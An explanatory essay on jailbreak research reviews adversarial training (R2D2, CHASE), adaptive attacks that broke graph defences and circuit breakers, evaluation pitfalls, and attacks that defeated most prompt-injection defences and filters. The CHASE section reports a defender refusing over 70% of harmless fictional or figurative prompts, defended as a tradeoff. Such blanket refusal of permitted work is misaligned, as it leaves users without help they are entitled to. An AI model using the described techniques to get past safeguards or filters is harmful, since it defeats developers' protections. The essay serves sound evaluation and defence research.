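R2D2 came out in the same month as the PGD paper and was trained against GCG, which is slower than PGD. *HarmBench* (2024), which introduced R2D2, reports these attack success rates on standard requests. TAP, like PAIR, uses a second language model to rewrite the prompt.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 0% | 58.5% | 68.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.9% | 9.8% | 7.3% |
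| Vicuna 7B | 90.2% | 63.4% | 65.0% |

R2D2 looks perfect against GCG but does about as badly as Vicuna against the two rewriting attacks. If the strongest of the three attacks sets the limit, R2D2's robustness is at most 32%, while that of Llama 2 7B, which was not trained against GCG, could be as high as 56%. R2D2 had learned to resist only one kind of attack, so training it with a faster version of that attack would probably have produced the same weakness sooner.

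Adversarial training takes less computation when the attacks don't have to be real text. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Sophie Xhonneux and colleagues train on attacks that alter the numerical vectors the model uses to represent tokens. Nobody could type these inputs, but training doesn't require that. The method therefore avoids the conversion back to tokens, which is the hardest part of Geisler's attack. PGD's projections are much more useful to a tester who has to show a working prompt than to someone who only wants to train a model.

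*CHASE* (2026) uses real text, without gradients or fixed templates. It trains one language model by reinforcement learning to rewrite dangerous requests until they get past a model's safeguards, then trains a defender on the rewrites. The paper reports that this protects against a broader range of attacks than training on fixed templates does. R2D2 had protected against too narrow a range.

The defender also refuses many harmless requests. *CHASE* measured this with XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones. The defender answered more than 60% of the prompts in the factual categories, but it refused more than 70% of those that involved figurative language, the privacy of fictional characters, or harmless situations presented as games or stories. *CHASE* defends these refusals as a necessary tradeoff for protection, because jailbreaks so often use fiction and role play. The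 tradeoff may be acceptable in a narrow customer-service tool, but the defender would make a poor writing assistant. Even on factual questions, a refusal rate of up to 40% is high.

None of these three projects trained a model against Geisler's PGD, and none of the titles listed for Geisler on ML Anthology mention adversarial training of a language model. The PGD paper was right that training would need attacks that take less compute, but so far other attacks have been used for it. PGD has been more useful for testing, including as one of the two search methods in the REINFORCE experiments.

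### Do cheap attacks help attackers too?

Geisler and colleagues acknowledge in the PGD paper that a faster jailbreak is also faster for criminals. They expect it to do more good than harm, for two reasons. The attack needs the model's parameters, so nobody can use it directly on commercial assistants whose parameters are secret, and the team didn't test it on any. Developers can also use it to study their models and train them to be more robust. The graph papers of 2021 and 2023 reach much the same conclusion, though the 2021 paper concedes that an adversary could abuse its attacks.

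The first reason does not protect models that anyone can download, including every model in the paper's experiments. It protects closed models only partly, since an attacker can develop a prompt on an open model and try it on a closed one. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* lists several projects that improve this kind of transfer. Extra speed may not help such an attacker much, though. When *Risk Under Pressure* tested transferred attacks, the risk rose over the first steps and then levelled off, even as the attack used more computation.

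The second reason is weaker than it looked in 2024, because adversarial training has since mostly used other methods. But speed matters more to developers than to attackers. Someone who wants one harmful answer from a downloaded model can easily wait ten minutes for it, but a developer who wants to test thousands of requests after every update can't wait that long for each one. PGD is most useful to that developer because it attacks prompts in large batches.

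## Must a defence be tested with attacks designed against it?

A tester who runs a fast attack with a good objective, but doesn't adapt it to the defence, learns only whether the defence stops that attack. In 2022, before his first paper on language models, Geisler and his co-authors measured how much adapting the attack matters on graphs.

### Seven defences for graphs

Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 published defences for graph neural networks and found that almost none had been tested with an adaptive attack. Researchers usually altered a graph to attack an undefended network, then tested the defended network on the same graph. The team sorted the 49 defences by how they work and picked seven to attack, usually the most cited in each category. They chose the seven before running any experiments, so they couldn't select defences that had proved easy to break. One of the seven was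 Soft-Median-GDC, from Geisler's own 2021 paper. It combines information from an item's neighbours by taking something close to a median, which gives a few false neighbours less influence than an average would.

Several defences did badly with their published settings, so the team retuned them to resist the new attacks better without losing accuracy on the unaltered graph. It tuned the undefended network in the same way.

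For attacks on the whole test set, the team recorded the accuracy $c(b)$ that remained after the strongest attack at each budget $b$. It compared this with the accuracy $a$ of a simple network that ignores the links:

$$\text{robustness} = \int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a\big)\, db$$

Here $b_0$ is the budget at which the two accuracies meet. Past that point, throwing away all the links would be the better defence.

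Measured robustness was on average 40% lower, in relative terms, under the adaptive attacks than under the usual ones. Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended network, and most of the others made little difference. Soft-Median-GDC was one of two that kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than its paper had reported. Geisler's team had already tested it with adaptive attacks in 2021, but the better attacks of 2022 still lowered its measured robustness, so an adaptive test can also be too weak.

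The study used two small citation graphs for its main results, and some defences did noticeably better on one than on the other. It also left out adversarial training, which Gosch and colleagues later got to work. The study is still good evidence that the published robustness figures were unreliable, but not that graphs can't be defended.

### Why a filter invites a different attack

Many of the defences started from an observation about one known attack. Jaccard-GCN, for example, deletes links between items with few features in common, because earlier attacks had mostly added links of that kind. It scores a link between two research papers by dividing the number of words they share by the number that appear in either. If the papers use 40 different words between them and share two, the score is 0.05, and a filter with a threshold of 0.1 deletes the link. An attacker who knows the rule adds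 links that score above 0.1. Mujkanovic and colleagues took about half an hour to get a first version of their attack working.

The team spent three days on SVD-GCN. This defence replaces the table of links with a simplified version that keeps the broad patterns and drops the fine detail, where the changes from one well-known attack mostly showed up. Ordinary attacks use up many of their allowed changes on links that the simplification removes, and the gradient through this step is too unstable to follow. The team estimated which added links would survive, used that estimate to guide the search, and tested the results on the complete defence. On the Cora-ML graph, changing 2% of the links reduced accuracy to below 24%. The defence's creators had also tried an adaptive attack, but it did much less damage.

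The best attack also varied with the defence. Adding links to well-connected items worked especially well against SVD-GCN, while removing links was unusually effective against Soft-Median-GDC and two other defences. A single altered graph is therefore unlikely to defeat every defence.

The team published its altered graphs so that others could try them on new defences. If a defence fails on one of these graphs, that establishes its weakness without a new attack. Passing is much weaker evidence of the defence's strength. In 15 of 16 comparisons, the attack made for a particular model did more damage than any attack made for another. SVD-GCN would have passed part of the test if the collection had left out the graphs designed to attack it. The team therefore calls the collection a bare minimum and says it can't replace an adaptive attack.

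A failed attack never proves that a defence is robust, so someone has to keep looking for a better attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues place the burden of proof on whoever proposes the defence, who should make a "reasonable effort" to break it. Half an hour, or even three days, is not much to ask before publication. But "reasonable effort" is vague, and people have little incentive to succeed at breaking their own work, so independent attackers are still needed.

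### Circuit breakers under successive tests

The same thing happened with a prominent defence for language models. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) wanted to avoid patching models against one attack after another. They reasoned that a model has to pass through certain internal states to write a harmful answer, whatever the prompt, so they trained it to disrupt those states.

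The training uses harmful text $x_s$ and ordinary text $x_r$. If $r(x)$ is the original model's internal representation of a text and $r'(x)$ is the retrained model's, the training minimises

$$c_s \max\big(0, \cos(r(x_s), r'(x_s))\big) + c_r \,\lVert r(x_r) - r'(x_r) \rVert_2$$

The cosine is 1 when two representations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore pushes the model's representations of harmful text away from the original ones, while the second keeps its representations of ordinary text unchanged. The weights $c_s$ and $c_r$ balance the two terms.

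On Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers cut the average success rate from 38.1% to 3.8% across nine attacks and a test with no attack. GCG's rate fell from 44.5% to 2.5%. General ability hardly changed, but the model refused 6.2% of requests in a sample of ordinary conversations, up from 2.2%. The attacks were not used in the model's training, so this was a harder test than using GCG against R2D2. But they were existing attacks that had not been adapted to circuit breakers.

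In one of these tests, the attacker could feed the model arbitrary numerical vectors in place of tokens. Zou and colleagues used this test to approximate the worst case and reported attack success rates of 15.7% on Mistral 7B and 9.6% on Llama 3. In 2024, Schwinn and Geisler strengthened the evaluation and reached 100% on both models.

They conceded that this kind of access is unrealistic for closed models, whose users can only submit text. Zou and colleagues had also called the attack "unrealistically strong". Other models failed completely under the same conditions, so the result doesn't show that circuit breakers are worse than other defences. The 100% result refutes Zou and colleagues' claim of worst-case robustness, which matters for models that anyone can download, but it doesn't show what an attacker could do with ordinary text.

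In the REINFORCE paper, Geisler and colleagues ran ordinary GCG on Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers and succeeded on 2% of requests, close to the original figure. With the expected-harm objective, the rate rose to 23%. It reached 50% when they then started the search from better answers, obtained by attacking Llama 3 without the defence. Using AdvPrefix openings as fixed targets gave only 14%, so better targets don't account for the whole gain.

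According to the paper's abstract, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 50%, but the two figures cover different sets of requests. The 50% covers only requests on which an attack had already beaten the undefended model. If these are the 73% of requests on which the expected-harm attack broke Llama 3, the success rate on the full set would be about 37%, still a large increase. Some of the successes may be false positives, because the defended model tended to stutter late in its answers and the judge that scored them had also guided the attack.

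A later result makes those doubts less important. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report a 100% attack success rate against circuit breakers on HarmBench. They also checked by hand that their attacks weren't exploiting weaknesses in the scoring.

The defence's developers limited their claims to harmful content in single-turn conversations. After the release, a critic gave an 80% chance that someone would find good jailbreaks within three months for whatever they open-sourced. Dan Hendrycks, the paper's last author, replied on the AI Alignment Forum as Dan H that even a 20% chance of nobody succeeding would be an enormous advance. He said the team had found a jailbreak by hand after about a week and had never claimed that jailbreaks were "solved once and for all", but he thought jailbreaking had become genuinely harder.

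Geisler's figures support that more modest claim. Circuit breakers reduced the success rate of the expected-harm attack from 73% to 23% when the attack started from the standard opening. But the later tests contradict the original paper's further claims that the method is "attack-agnostic" and offers a way out of the cat-and-mouse game between attackers and defenders.

### What can make an adaptive result unreliable?

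An adaptive attack can also give a misleading number. In their position paper, Beyer and colleagues start with sample size. Suppose an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{150}} \approx 0.041$$

and the 95% interval runs from 42% to 58%. A rival attack at 55% might be no better at all. The paper lists studies that used as few as 40 or 50 requests.

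Small choices in the setup can affect an attack's measured success rate as much as luck does. The team ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B in several ways that a careful researcher might choose, varying the conversation format, the numerical precision and the rules for permitted tokens. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85% with a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and was 47% without one. Two papers could therefore report success rates 14 points apart for the same attack on the same model without either containing an obvious mistake.

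Measured attack success rates also depend on the judge. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million answers and found that the rates differed by up to 25% for some attacks and up to 24% for some models. They also cite evidence that judges give more false alarms on models with circuit breakers than on others. These findings bear directly on Geisler's 23% and 50% and are a good reason to give more weight to the hand-checked result.

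False alarms become more likely when an attack gets many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, an attack that draws 100 independent harmless answers has a 63% chance of at least one false success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* estimates the effect by multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also call harmful. If the judge's precision is 50%, a reported success rate of 60% drops to 30%. In one comparison, this correction moved Best-of-N, which samples many randomly altered versions of a request, from first place to last. Using several judges together didn't solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed on the wrong verdict.

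Judges can also miss successful attacks. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changes to an answer, such as to its style, could raise the share of harmful answers a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. A low attack success rate may therefore be due more to the judge's errors than to the model's robustness. Beyer and colleagues recommend reporting results from more than one judge and checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defence.

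Their paper also gives arguments against its own demands. Small datasets make research faster and affordable for universities, and 50 requests are enough to show a large effect. Language is ambiguous, so it may be wrong to ask for a perfectly objective measure of harm, and judges are already improving. Image generation advanced quickly even though the measures used often disagreed with human perception. The most radical objection is that capable models may learn to mislead their testers, in which case researchers should study what happens inside models instead of refining tests of their answers.

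A small dataset can be enough to refute a claim. If a paper reports that attacks on its defence almost never succeed, 20 successes on 50 requests, checked by hand, are enough to show that it is wrong. Ranking two defences that differ by eight percentage points takes far more data and a consistent setup. Most of the evidence from Geisler's group on circuit breakers is used to refute a claim, so it holds up against much of the group's own criticism, though the exact percentages are less reliable.

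### Has the field adopted the standard?

By late 2025, most defences for language models were no longer tested with strong adaptive attacks, according to Nasr and colleagues, whose team includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They consider testing worse than it was for older machine-learning systems a decade ago. Researchers typically reuse a fixed set of known attack prompts or run a general-purpose attack without adapting it to the defence.

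The team attacked 12 recent defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads during a task. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. The team followed each defence's own test procedure where it could, so the figures aren't suitable for ranking the defences. They do show that the pattern from the graph study extends well beyond circuit breakers.

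An automated attack on MELON, a defence that looks for signs of prompt injection, succeeded 76% of the time without explicit knowledge of the defence's design and 95% of the time with full knowledge. Knowing the design therefore helped, but most of the attack's success came from searching persistently and learning from the system's responses.

These results support Geisler's demand for adaptive attacks more than they support his preferred tools. Nasr and colleagues describe current gradient-based attacks on language models as unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. In a competition with more than 500 participants, human attackers collectively succeeded in every scenario of a selected subset, while an automated attack succeeded in 69%. A good adaptive test today may therefore need human attackers as well as an algorithm.

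Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, show a similar gap. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 scenarios in which an attacking model changes its approach over several rounds based on the defender's responses. The attacker's first attempt succeeds only 0–1% of the time, so a test that stopped there would make the defenders look almost perfect.

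There is less evidence about developers' own safety reports. Nasr and colleagues cite 2025 publications by Meta's Llama team and by xAI among those that reuse fixed sets of attack prompts. Beyer and colleagues note that leading companies have extensive internal tests but still use public datasets so that others can compare the results. These companies may also run adaptive tests internally. Nasr and colleagues urge companies to continue their work with human attackers and to give those attackers full details of the defences.

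### From small open models to deployed systems

Most of Geisler's experiments attack a single model with 2 to 8 billion parameters. A commercial service may use a much larger model and filter both its inputs and its outputs, so an attacker has to get a harmful request past the filters as well as the model's training. A 50% attack success rate on Llama 3 with circuit breakers therefore can't be used to estimate the success rate on such a service.

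A tester can't estimate how often attacks will beat a model and its filter together by multiplying their separate failure rates, because an adaptive attacker searches for inputs that beat both at once. If an attack beats the model half the time and an unrelated filter misses one harmful answer in ten, multiplying gives 5%, but an adaptive attacker could succeed more often. Nasr and colleagues tested four filters against prompt injection. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three, including a commercial product from Google, and 71% of the time against the fourth. They still call filters useful because filters stop unsophisticated attacks.

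Their automated attacker had access to each filter's verdict and confidence score, which a deployed service may hide. Services can also detect a stream of similar suspicious requests and close the account. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excludes commercial models partly because sending them harmful requests often led to suspensions. These obstacles slow real attackers, but they also make it harder for outside researchers to check a company's claims.

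Companies also tend to make a different kind of claim. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic, which has developed filters called Constitutional Classifiers, says nobody has found a universal jailbreak (one method that works across many kinds of request) for its Claude Mythos model. The US government had responded to one jailbreak, which the company described as potentially narrow. A system could resist every universal jailbreak and still fail on many requests when each is attacked with a different prompt. In Geisler's tests, the attack searches for a separate prompt for each request, so the success rates neither confirm nor contradict a claim like Anthropic's.

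White-box tests of small models are better for judging a training method. If circuit breakers fail on an open model, a company that uses circuit breakers has good reason not to rely on them alone, even if it also adds filters.
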